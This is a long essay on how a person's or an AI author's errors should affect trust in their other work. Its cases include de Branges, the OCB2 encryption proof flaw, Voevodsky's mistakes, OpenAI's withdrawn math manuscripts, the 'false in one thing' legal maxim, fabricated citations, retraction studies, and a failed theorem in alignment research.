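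A made-up example shows roughly how much his reputation mattered. Suppose a careful group approves 90% of valid proofs and 5% of invalid ones, so its approval multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by 18. If readers start with a 50% chance that an author's proof is valid, one approval raises it to 95%. If they start at 5% because of the author's record, one approval raises it only to 49%, but a second independent approval raises it to 94%. The bad reputation therefore adds about one round of checking, which is a real burden but doesn't justify leaving the proof unread.

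De Branges's success did not make his later claims reliable. In June 2004 he posted a 124-page paper claiming to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and he kept revising it for years. In December 2008 he posted a new proof of the invariant subspace conjecture, after his 1964 proof had turned out to be wrong. MacTutor's account, last updated in 2010, reports that most mathematicians doubted the Riemann proof. The mathematician Béla Bollobás thought the earlier failed proofs had damaged de Branges's reputation, but he considered it possible that de Branges had succeeded this time.

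An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. It gives very little reason to trust de Branges's judgment of his own work, because most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis and someone else's valid proof can't fix a gap in his.

His description of how he works is more informative than the number of his errors. He told his interviewer that he concentrates on one thing, forgets the rest, and later finds that "there's been an omission". Someone who works this way could leave gaps in a proof on any subject. The same concentration may also have helped him finish a proof that others had failed to find for 68 years.

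### A proof whose steps did not fit together

OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and attaches a short tag so that the recipient can detect forgeries. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that breaking it would require breaking the cipher inside it. ISO, the international standards body, adopted it in 2009. In October 2018, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker who obtains the encryption of a single suitable message can forge another encrypted message. The attack always succeeds and takes almost no computation.

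OCB2 splits a message into blocks and uses a cipher that scrambles one block at a time under a secret key. Before each use of the cipher, it adds a secret mask that depends on the block's position. It adds the same mask again afterwards for every block except the last.

Rogaway first proved that the masked cipher behaves like an ideal one, provided that an attacker never makes it use both one mask and two masks at the same position. He then proved that OCB2 would be secure if its masked cipher were ideal. Inoue and Minematsu found that the two results don't combine, because OCB2 doesn't prevent an attacker from violating that condition. The attacker asks for the encryption of a two-block message, which uses two masks at position 1, and then sends the recipient a one-block forgery. The recipient uses only one mask at position 1, because it is now the last position.

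The forgery takes a few lines of algebra. Let E be the cipher and let ⊕ mean adding two blocks bit by bit, so that anything added twice cancels out. The masks are multiples of a secret value L. They are 2L at position 1, 4L at position 2, and 6L for the tag of a one-block message, where 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. The attacker picks a first block equal to λ, the code that OCB2 uses for the length of a full block, and any full second block M₂. The encrypted blocks are:

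C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ λ)

C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ λ)

The attacker knows M₂ and C₂, and adding them gives E(4L ⊕ λ). The attacker then sends C₁ ⊕ λ as a one-block ciphertext. The recipient decrypts it by adding E(2L ⊕ λ), which leaves 2L ⊕ λ. The correct tag for this message is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ λ), which equals E(4L ⊕ λ), the value the attacker already has.

Adding the missing second mask to the last block repairs OCB2. OCB1 and OCB3 were never open to this attack. OCB1 uses a clearly separate mask for the last block, while OCB3 applies two masks to a full last block and uses a separate mask for a partial one. All three came from Rogaway, working with various co-authors, and share the same general structure, but the attack depended on a detail that only OCB2 had.

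The flaw lasted 14 years, although cryptographers had studied OCB2 extensively and copied its proof strategy in many later designs. OCB2's inclusion in an ISO standard offered less assurance than it seemed to, since the same standard contained a second faulty scheme. Inoue and Minematsu at first underestimated the damage, reporting that their attacks did not break OCB2's privacy. Other groups extended the work that autumn, and the combined paper by Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) showed that an attacker who can send their own ciphertexts could recover whole messages.

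Cryptographers mostly did not extend their distrust of OCB2 to OCB3. Bernstein (2018) called the OCB2 story "terrifying" but thought OCB3 seemed safe. An international competition for authenticated encryption included OCB3 in its final selection in 2019. *On the Quantum Security of OCB* (Maram, Masny and colleagues, 2022) still described both OCB1 and OCB3 as secure against attackers without quantum computers.

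Liénardy and Lafitte, in *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2023), found a small flaw in OCB3's proof. A nonce is a value that the sender must use only once. The proof assumed that a certain internal value would never be zero, but the specification allowed nonces of fewer than six bits, which make it zero. With an empty nonce, an attacker's first forgery attempt has a 1 in 8 chance of success, while the theorem's limit was about 1 in 2¹²¹. Forbidding such short nonces fixes the flaw, and users who followed the recommended length of 96 bits were safe.

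This flaw was much less serious, but it was the same kind of mistake. In each proof, a lemma held only if the attacker kept to a condition that the scheme did not enforce. Cryptographers were right in 2018 that the attack on OCB2 did not work on OCB3, but OCB2's failure was still a good reason to search OCB3's proof for other unenforced conditions. That search could have found the problem with short nonces years earlier.

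Inoue and Minematsu list errors in the security proofs of several schemes by other designers, so the habit may belong to the field, and it would be a stretch to call it a personal failing of Rogaway's. Rogaway has also been open about the error. On his page *OCB* (2023), he marks OCB2 "Buggy! Don't use this."

### Errors protected by trust

Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. In his 2014 lecture *Univalent Foundations*, he described two unrelated errors of his own that had persisted for years.

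In a 1989 paper, Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov claimed to prove that a certain kind of algebraic object can represent every shape, if shapes count as the same whenever one can be deformed into the other. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that this could not be true. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure they were right until the autumn of 2013.

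Voevodsky gave two reasons for the delay. Simpson had a counterexample but could not say which step of the original proof was wrong, so the mistake could just as easily have been in Simpson's paper. Voevodsky and Kapranov also had strong reputations by then. Other mathematicians quietly stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged Voevodsky or Kapranov about it. This protected the other mathematicians' work but did not help Voevodsky, because nobody told him about their doubts.

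The other error was in a paper Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. He, Andrei Suslin and Eric Friedlander relied on it to avoid using the first lemma in a groundbreaking 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch. Bloch's paper was in the area that became motivic cohomology, which applies methods from the study of shapes to algebraic equations. Suslin had found a mistake in the lemma's proof soon after the paper was published, which left almost all of its claims unsupported. From 1993 several groups studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed the error.

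In 1999–2000 Voevodsky gave lectures on the subject while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. The theorems that depended on it had rested on a faulty proof for several years without anyone knowing. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough to support all of them, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

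A new proof of Bloch's lemma, made public in 1993, replaced one paragraph with 30 pages and used an older result by Mark Spivakovsky. At about the same time, Spivakovsky announced a proof of a famous conjecture on the resolution of singularities. Mathematicians believed that proof for several years until someone found a mistake in it. The failed proof and the older result did not rely on each other, and mathematicians eventually accepted the new proof of Bloch's lemma.

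Voevodsky thought so many readers had missed his error because people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to follow, and resembles arguments they know to be correct. This can make a good reputation misleading. For example, if a trusted author makes a mistake in 5% of her lemmas and readers catch a tenth of those mistakes, about 4.5% of her accepted lemmas will be wrong. If an unknown author makes a mistake in 10% of lemmas but readers catch four-fifths of the mistakes, the figure is only about 2%, even though the unknown author is less careful.

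By contrast, critics' suspicion of de Branges helped make his proof one of the more thoroughly examined of its time. If readers check only the authors they distrust, an author with no known errors may simply not have been checked.

Voevodsky's errors did not make his other results false. *The mathematical work of Vladimir Voevodsky* (Grayson, 2018), a memorial talk, lists his final proof of the Bloch–Kato conjecture, published in 2010, among the main events of his career. But the errors changed how he worked. Around 2000 he was developing mathematics even more complicated than the work in which he had made the mistakes. Writing it out in full would have taken enormous effort, the text would have been very hard to read, and he did not know who would find the mistakes in it. Quanta Magazine (2015) reports that he feared "an accumulation of mistakes" as proofs came to rely on other proofs that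 nobody had checked reliably.

He concluded that computers would have to check proofs. Programs for this, called proof assistants, had existed since the 1960s, but around 2000 he could not find a practical one. He partly blamed the standard foundations of mathematics, which could not directly express the objects he was studying. From 2005 he worked on ideas for a replacement, which he called univalent foundations. By 2014 he was doing mathematics with a proof assistant, and said he no longer had to worry all the time about mistakes in his arguments.

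### Three withdrawals out of 722

OpenAI's October 2026 release raised the same questions about an AI author. The company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) and, according to Retraction Watch, revised 14 others. The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and one updated citation. In total, the company revised or withdrew 2.4% of the manuscripts within a day.

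Neither percentage is an error rate. The three withdrawals all came from one sign error, so they count as one mistake. But a day is a very short time to check 722 manuscripts, given that the flaw in Voevodsky's lemma went unnoticed through about six years of seminars. If readers found a twentieth of the serious errors on the first day, one discovery would suggest about 20 in all. The twentieth is a guess, but Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up.

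How OpenAI produced the manuscripts is another reason to expect this. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The release covered 372 of them. If the model wrote a wrong solution to each of the others, failures outnumbered successes by almost ten to one, and about 36 false results would have entered the release even if OpenAI's checks let through only 1% of the wrong solutions.

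The sign error is stronger evidence about the other manuscripts than de Branges's 1964 mistake was about his 1984 proof, because the same model wrote them all for one project and the same company decided what to publish. But the 722 manuscripts are not all equally suspect. The Xena Project (November 2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, reports that about 45% of them, or roughly 325, came with code that a proof assistant can check. A proof assistant would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, so invalid proofs should be concentrated among the other 397 or so.

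Mathematicians could estimate the error rate in that group by checking a random sample. If they checked 60 manuscripts and found no serious errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the group were flawed, since at a 5% rate, a sample of 60 would be clean only about one time in 20. This assumes they would catch every serious error. If they caught only 60% of the flawed manuscripts, they could rule out only rates above about 8%.

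### What a computer check replaces

In these cases, each flawed step undermined only the results that relied on it. Suspicion of an author can extend to all of their work, but people need it only for results they can't check well enough. The table gives the chance that an accepted proof is wrong for two imaginary authors, one who is wrong in 90% of her proofs and one who is wrong in 1%.

| What accepted the proof | Author wrong 90% of the time | Author wrong 1% of the time |
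|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 1% |
| A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong proofs | 78% | 0.4% |
| A proof assistant that accepts one wrong proof in a million | 0.0009% | 0.000001% |

The author's record still matters a great deal after an ordinary review, but it makes no practical difference after the computer check because both risks are negligible. The one-in-a-million figure is illustrative, and the table leaves out the chance that either check rejects a valid proof.

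A proof assistant achieves this because its user has to write every step in a formal language, and the program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The rules are the same for a Fields medallist, a student and an AI model. SciLogs' *Voevodsky's Mathematical Revolution* reports Voevodsky's prediction that this would soon let mathematicians collaborate freely even with people whose skills they doubted.

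A computer check of Rogaway's 2004 proof would very probably have exposed the gap. To combine his two results, he would have had to prove that the attacker always meets the condition in the first one, and the program would have rejected that step because the claim is false. The same applies to the assumption about short nonces in OCB3.

Readers still have to make sure the computer checked the right statement. A formal theorem may leave out a case, define a term in an unusual way, or assume something that the accompanying paper does not mention. If an AI model wrote both the paper and the code, whether the two agree still depends partly on the model's reliability. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so a reader can often check them without reading the proof.

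A valid theorem can also fail to protect anyone in practice. OCB3's security depends on the sender never reusing a nonce, so even a correct proof doesn't help a sender who reuses one. Validity also doesn't settle whether a paper gives proper credit. Two months before the October release, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported complaints about the company's academic conduct in earlier proofs. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. A computer can check that, but people had to judge whether the company had respected academic norms.

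Most safety arguments combine steps that a computer could check with steps that it couldn't. A proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from the assumption that staff answered a survey accurately. But a reviewer has to judge from evidence whether they did and whether enough of them were surveyed, and the reviewer's record still matters for those judgments.

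## Which errors tell most about the person who made them

Some errors in a reviewer's record should affect trust in her far more than others. Suppose she approved a survey with a wrong tally. She may have known it was wrong, skipped the recount, been too sure of a figure she remembered, repeated a mistake a colleague had already pointed out, or misread a table that would have confused almost anyone. These explanations have very different implications for her other approvals, even though the flaw in the survey is the same.

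### The courtroom maxim

Jurors often have to judge witnesses whose statements they cannot check. A common-law maxim for this is *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, "false in one thing, false in everything". Historians have traced it to English treason trials of the late seventeenth century, and it may be older. At first, jurors had to treat a witness who had lied under oath about one matter as unreliable on all others. By the early nineteenth century, English judges told juries they could draw this conclusion but did not have to. Lord Ellenborough reasoned in 1809 that a person who has broken an oath about one fact may still feel bound by an oath later.

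American courts that keep the maxim usually limit it to deliberate lies that matter to the case. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Li v. Holder* (2013), an asylum case, that a witness can be mistaken and still be believable, but that one who knowingly lies about something important has shown that their word deserves little trust. The court's model jury instruction, *6.9 Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), lets jurors disbelieve everything such a witness said or accept the parts they think are true, and reminds them that people often forget or misremember things. California's instruction, CALCRIM (2006), is slightly stronger because it says jurors "should consider" disbelieving the rest.

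A made-up example shows why the limit to deliberate lies matters. Suppose 90% of witnesses are honest. If 40% of honest witnesses and 60% of dishonest ones get a date wrong, a wrong date lowers the chance that a witness is honest from 90% to 86%. If 1% of honest witnesses and 50% of dishonest ones tell a deliberate lie about something important, one such lie lowers that chance from 90% to 15%.

Courts rarely have direct proof that an error was deliberate. Enying Li, the applicant in the Ninth Circuit case, sought asylum on two grounds, religious persecution and a forced abortion. She testified that she had attended a house church in China for 19 months, but also that she had not been baptised because members had to practise there for six to twelve months first. She also gave conflicting accounts of when and why she had obtained a passport. None of this concerned the abortion, yet the court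 let the immigration authorities disbelieve both claims because the same person had made them. One judge dissented, objecting that doubts about one claim should not count against a separate one. The maxim requires a conscious lie, and the authorities had inferred one from contradictions that confusion might also explain.

The Seventh Circuit's *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007) shows how a judge can mistake a harmless detail for evidence of dishonesty. An immigration judge had disbelieved Henry Kadia, an asylum seeker from Cameroon, partly because his written statement and a supporting affidavit both spelled "diehard" as "die heart", which led the judge to suspect that Kadia had forged the affidavit. The appeals court pointed out that "die heart" is a common variant in Cameroonian English. It called the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" discredited, quoted the evidence scholar John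 Henry Wigmore's description of it as "primitive psychology", and faulted the judge for not separating important lies from innocent mistakes and harmless exaggerations. Kadia got a new hearing, although the court did not rule that he had told the truth.

Even a proven lie does not discredit evidence that doesn't depend on the liar's word. The Ninth Circuit quotes another appeals court's view that one false document can cast doubt on the rest of an applicant's evidence if that evidence is uncorroborated. It also discusses a woman whose account of religious persecution an immigration judge had disbelieved. That finding was irrelevant to her later claim about China's one-child policy, because nobody disputed that she had American-born children.

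Some courts defend the maxim as a deterrent. The Supreme Court of Pakistan, in *Criminal Miscellaneous Application No. 200 of 2019*, made it part of the country's criminal law after deciding that earlier courts' refusal to apply it had encouraged false witnesses. India's Supreme Court took the opposite view in 2025, ruling that the maxim is "at best, a rule of caution", according to the legal news site Verdictum, so judges need not discard all of a witness's evidence because some of it is wrong. A harsh rule can discourage lying even when it leads courts to reject true testimony, but it is much harder to defend as a way of establishing what happened.

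A reviewer who reports a check she never made has committed the equivalent of perjury. If she wrote that she had recounted a survey and colleagues learn that she hadn't, they should recheck every approval that rests on her word. An arithmetic mistake in a recount she did make wouldn't give them the same reason to doubt her other work.

### References to papers that don't exist

Carelessness can reveal nearly as much about a person as dishonesty when an error shows that they skipped a whole step. An invented reference is the clearest example. Anyone who tries to open the cited paper will discover that it doesn't exist, so an author who publishes the reference almost certainly never tried. A wrong page number reveals less, because an author can read a paper closely and still copy the number incorrectly.

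*Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, reports an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The team's software compared references with publication database records, then searched four databases for any that didn't match. A reference counted as fabricated if its title appeared in none of the four. The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

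Three people checked a sample and confirmed 91% of the software's findings. About one flagged reference in eleven was a false alarm, so someone should check each flag by hand before accusing an author. The team did not estimate how many invented references the software missed, so the true rate could be higher.

An invented reference is much stronger evidence that an author is careless than a clean list is that the author is careful. If a careless author pastes in 40 references from a chatbot, each with a 2% chance of being invented, there is a 55% chance that at least one is invented. If this happens to only one careful author in 1,000, an invented reference is about 550 times as probable from the careless author. Someone who was 95% sure that an author was careful should be only about 3% sure after finding one. A clean list would raise that 95% only to 98%, because careless authors produce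 clean lists nearly half the time.

A reference list with no invented sources will probably become even less informative about its author. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from search tools built for academic work and found that they almost never invent sources, because they retrieve real papers and check each citation with ordinary code. But they still cite real papers for claims those papers don't support. An author who switches to such a tool can stop publishing invented references without reading any more than before.

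In May 2026 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, clarified its penalties for unchecked AI output. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich announced them in a statement that FlowingData (2026) reproduced. Authors are responsible for everything in their papers, whatever tool produced it. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what a language model wrote, arXiv bans them for a year because, Dietterich wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the ban, arXiv accepts their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

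That reason concerns one paper, but the penalty covers everything the authors try to post for at least a year. The wider penalty makes sense as a deterrent, and also if people carry their checking habits from paper to paper. The requirement that follows the ban is a discount on trust, since it adds a round of checking but leaves the authors free to publish. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Enforcement elsewhere is rare. Topaz told the news site ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

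A paper can have sound results despite a careless bibliography. One member of a team may run an excellent experiment while another pastes references into the introduction the night before the deadline. If one of those references is invented but the experiment does not depend on it, the direct evidence for the results is unaffected.

This objection is right about logical dependency, but it doesn't justify trusting results that readers can't check. Most experimental papers depend on dull steps that leave no visible trace, such as recounting a sample or checking that two files use the same units. An author who skipped one dull step is more likely to have skipped others. Where an error appears also matters. Besides invented references, CERN Courier (2026) mentions a leftover language model instruction to fill in the real numbers. Finding that instruction in a table of results casts doubt on the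 results themselves.

Retraction Watch reported two cases that show why it helps to ask the author for an explanation. Three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher asked them to verify the references and retracted the editorial when their answers did not resolve the problem. In Sweden, someone anonymously accused Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, of including hallucinated references in a book. She denied that they were fabricated and attributed the problems to "ordinary editing mistakes", and the national misconduct board dismissed the case. A garbled reference to a real article can look invented, but the person who cited it can usually produce the article.

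An invented reference is stronger evidence about a paper's authors than about its reviewers, because journals rarely ask reviewers to look up every source. But it would count heavily against a reviewer assigned to check the sources.

### Overconfidence and repetition

An error also reveals more if the person was sure of the answer. Suppose that when two reviewers say they are 99% sure, the well-calibrated one is wrong 1% of the time and the overconfident one 15% of the time. The overconfident reviewer is then 15 times as likely to make an error at that level of confidence. If both say they are 60% sure, and the first is wrong 40% of the time and the second 50%, the ratio is only 1.25. This comparison requires reviewers to state their confidence, which is a good reason to ask for a percentage before anyone knows the answer.

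A forgivable error can become a serious one when someone repeats it after having it explained. In the hypothetical pool of reviewers, two unrelated ordinary misses lower the chance that a reviewer is careful from 80% to 50%. If a colleague had explained the first miss to her and she missed the same kind of flaw again, and careful reviewers do this 5% of the time and careless ones 40%, the second miss would lower the chance to 20% instead of 50%. A careful person may well not know that blank answers can end up counted as "no", but she would normally start checking for it after learning it once.

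The Seventh Circuit rejected the idea that one false statement discredits a witness, but it gave immigration judges less deference because of their "repeated egregious failures". Judge Richard Posner wrote that "deference is earned; it is not a birthright". These positions are consistent, since he objected to drawing large conclusions from small slips and had a long list of reversed decisions as evidence. One member of the Board of Immigration Appeals had decided more than 50 cases in a day, or nearly one every ten minutes. Anyone working at that speed would make serious errors, so a pattern like this may be stronger evidence about the workload than about the person. Replacing the board member without reducing the caseload would probably not help much.

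### What a retraction does to earlier work

What scientists continue to cite shows how they respond to colleagues' errors. In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) compared biomedical researchers who had a paper retracted with similar researchers who had not. Citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% on average. Eminent scientists lost more citations than less eminent ones after misconduct, but the study found no such difference after honest error. Honest errors apparently did not lead colleagues to withdraw the extra trust they place in eminent scientists.

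Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, studied whether the effect of a retraction on citations to an author's earlier work depends on who reported the error. They compared 45,039 earlier papers by 1,737 authors, each with a single retraction, with papers from the same field and year that had followed a similar citation pattern before the retraction. When someone other than the authors had reported the problem, citations to the earlier papers fell by 4.7% in the first two years and by 12.5% after five or more. When the authors had reported it themselves, there was no statistically significant loss.

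After five years, the retracted papers' annual citations were down 86% if the authors had reported the error and 82% if they hadn't. Readers therefore seem to have dropped the failed result in both cases, but distrusted the authors only if someone else had exposed the problem. Authors with several retractions lost more citations to their earlier work.

The 12.5% loss per paper adds up because the authors had an average of 26 earlier papers each. Lu and colleagues calculate that after five years these papers together lost about 5.4 citations a year, more than the 2.9 a year that the average retracted paper lost. None of the earlier papers had been retracted, but that doesn't prove they were sound. The study therefore shows how much trust the authors lost without establishing how much of that loss they deserved.

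Citations are also a crude measure of trust, because authors may cite a paper without knowing it was retracted. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* describes a set of clinical trials in which retractions and other editorial notices had little effect on how often the trials were cited. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, when citations to such papers were already near or past their natural peak.

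Coauthors don't share blame equally either. Jin and Jones report that eminent coauthors of a retracted paper lost few citations to their earlier work, while less eminent ones lost many, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. This is compatible with Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger's finding, because they compared eminent and obscure scientists across retractions, while Jin and Jones looked at how the damage was divided among coauthors. If one of two authors must be at fault, and readers already thought the junior one ten times as likely to be careless, they will put a 91% chance on the junior author. That estimate is only as accurate as the reputations it is based on, and the famous author may have a clean record because readers trusted the work too much to check it, as happened with Voevodsky.

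### Errors that people report themselves

Lu and colleagues offer two explanations for why authors who reported their own errors saw no penalty. Authors may tend to report errors that are more innocent or easier to explain, or other scientists may reward them for coming forward. Authors initiated only 22% of the retractions in the study, so those who did are not a typical group.

A third possibility is that readers are reasoning correctly. Suppose careful researchers make a certain kind of error in 10% of their papers and report 60% of these errors before anyone else notices. Careless researchers make the same kind of error in 20% of their papers and report 15%. A self-reported error then appears in 6% of careful researchers' papers and 3% of careless researchers' papers, so it is evidence that the author is careful. A reader who was 80% sure that an author was careful should be 89% sure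 after seeing a self-reported error.

An error of the same kind that the author didn't report should lower the probability that the author is careful, to 48%, if outsiders are equally likely to find the remaining errors of careful and careless researchers. The rates are invented, but the result holds whenever careful researchers' greater willingness to find and report errors outweighs their tendency to make fewer. It would weaken if careless researchers learned to report trivial errors for credit, or reported errors only when they knew a critic was about to publish.

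Timing therefore matters, and a recent case falls between the extremes. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. The paper won a major prize in February 2026. *Science* later attached an expression of concern, which warns readers of a possible problem while the journal investigates. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers "were later made aware" of inconsistencies that made some published numbers hard to reproduce.

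They then investigated and told the journal that they had applied the rules for screening participants inconsistently in the paper and the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. They supplied a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating this when it published the notice.

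The researchers deserve less credit than if they had found the first problem unprompted, but more than if they had disputed it or waited for the journal to act. Their public dataset also made it possible to notice that the numbers did not match. The error is some evidence about how carefully they prepared data for release, because rerunning the published code on the published data should have revealed a mismatch.

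The error is much weaker evidence against the researchers' conclusion. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Those experiments did not use the faulty dataset, so they support the finding even for readers who distrust the original team. Nyhan also argued that journals should rerun authors' code on their data before publishing, which would catch this kind of error however careful the authors were.

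### How judges of errors go wrong

People who judge errors have predictable weaknesses. The psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston (1987), in *Social Judgment and Social Memory*, found that bad behaviour affects impressions of someone's honesty more than good behaviour does, while success affects impressions of ability more than failure does. They attribute this to people giving more weight to behaviour that seems to separate one type of person from another. Theft is a strong sign of dishonesty because honest people rarely steal, whereas even thieves behave honestly most of the time. Solving a very hard problem is similarly a strong sign of ability, because people without ability rarely manage it, whereas failure is common even among able people.

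This pattern is largely sensible, and it resembles the courts' distinction between lies and mistakes. But observers misjudge people when they put an error in the wrong category. Missing a subtle flaw is a failure of ability, and a colleague who treats it as a breach of trust is overreacting. A skipped check is harder to classify. Recounting a survey takes no talent, and careful people seldom skip it, so a skipped recount is closer to a lie than to a missed flaw in how much it reveals about the reviewer, even if the reviewer deceived nobody. A colleague who excuses it because clever people make mistakes is taking it too lightly.

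In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that participants lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Participants chose between the model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

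A missed flaw can be a reason to distrust a program more than a human reviewer, because the program may miss the same flaw every time, while a tired reviewer may catch it the next morning. But that only justifies looking for repeated errors, not replacing the program with a reviewer who misses more. An organisation that uses both human and AI reviewers can compare them on the same planted flaws instead of relying on whichever miss people happen to remember.

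How much a missed flaw should lower trust depends on how easy it was to catch, and hindsight is the greatest obstacle to judging that. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely all along than the others did, and they were mostly unaware that knowing it had affected their judgment.

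A manager who already knows where a flaw is can think it was easy to find when it was only of ordinary difficulty, and so lose far too much trust in the reviewer who missed it. Warning the manager about hindsight bias is unlikely to be enough if people don't notice how it affects them.

A better approach is to give the original document to ten reviewers who haven't heard about the flaw. They should get the same instructions and time as the first reviewer, and the document should be one of several so that they don't read it with unusual suspicion. If three of the ten find the flaw, the true share of such reviewers who would catch it could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. That range is wide, but the result still makes it very unlikely that nearly everyone would have caught the flaw. If all ten find it within minutes, the manager should ask the first reviewer whether she read that page.

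## A failed theorem in alignment research

Alignment researchers also build on proofs that few people have checked. On 21 August 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who study when different minds form the same concepts, posted a theorem online. The next day they used it to settle a question that had held up their work for months. In mid-October Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the theorem was false. Much of the discussion was in public comments, so readers can see what people believed and when.

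### What the theorem was for

Two minds can make the same predictions while thinking in different concepts, so an AI system might predict the world as well as people do without having a counterpart to a particular human concept. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for conditions under which one mind's concepts must translate into another's. They studied latent variables, which are quantities a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly.

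Wentworth and Lorell give temperature as one example. If a gas has settled to an even temperature, measuring any sizeable part of it gives about the same reading, a property they call redundancy. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one part of the gas from the detailed state of a distant part. They call this mediation, because the temperature accounts for whatever the parts have in common. A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two agents make the same predictions, and one agent's latent is natural while the other's mediates, then the mediating latent determines the natural one.

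A natural latent is deterministic if each observation alone nearly fixes its value. A stochastic one only has to meet a weaker condition, that someone who knows one observation learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. Temperature combined with an unrelated random number is stochastic but not deterministic, because no measurement of the gas reveals the number. Deterministic latents give cleaner guarantees of translation, but stochastic ones are easier to test for in data. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one of similar quality does. The August theorem was a step in their own proof of this.

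### Nine times the error

The theorem measures errors by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions P and Q:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P × ln(P/Q)

It is zero if the distributions match, and large if Q gives a very low probability to something fairly likely under P.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations and Λ a latent variable. Suppose that once X₂ is known, X₁ reveals at most a small amount ε more about Λ, and vice versa. Now replace Λ with Λ′, a random draw from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Once X₂ is known, X₁ reveals nothing more about Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) claimed to prove, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, that once X₁ is known, X₂ reveals at most 9ε more about Λ′.

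They first scaled the errors down by replacing Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and otherwise takes a fixed, uninformative value. This multiplies every error by exactly p, so any counterexample to the theorem could be turned into one with arbitrarily small errors. To prove the theorem, it would therefore be enough to rule out counterexamples with tiny errors.

They then replaced KL divergence with something easier to handle. KL divergence is not a true distance, because going from A to B and then from B to C can cost less in total than going straight from A to C. For tiny errors, they substituted twice the squared Hellinger distance:

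2 × the sum, over all outcomes, of (√P − √Q)²

Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of square roots, so the usual rules of geometry apply. The last step of the proof connects the two distributions of interest by a path of three segments, each at most √(ε/2) long. The straight-line distance between them is therefore at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling that bound gives 9ε.

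A numerical search seemed to support the result. The worst case it found suggested a true limit of about 8ε, just below the proven one, and Wentworth and Lorell expected that a better proof could lower the limit to 4ε.

### Where the proof breaks

The substitution is accurate only if the ratio of P to Q is close to 1 for the outcomes that matter. Small errors don't guarantee this, because an outcome can contribute little to the error just by being rare. The scaling step makes errors small in this way, by multiplying both probabilities by the same number, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

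Suppose one outcome has probability 0.4z under P and 0.1z under Q, and a single other outcome takes up the rest. When z is small:

KL divergence ≈ 0.4z × ln 4 − 0.3z ≈ 0.255z

Twice the squared Hellinger distance ≈ 2z(√0.4 − √0.1)² = 0.2z

The KL divergence and its substitute both shrink to zero with z, but the KL divergence stays about 27% larger. An error of 27% might have required only a slightly larger constant in the theorem. But the gap grows without limit as the ratio between the two probabilities becomes more extreme. If the probabilities are z and a millionth of z, the KL divergence is about 12.8z and the substitute about 2z.

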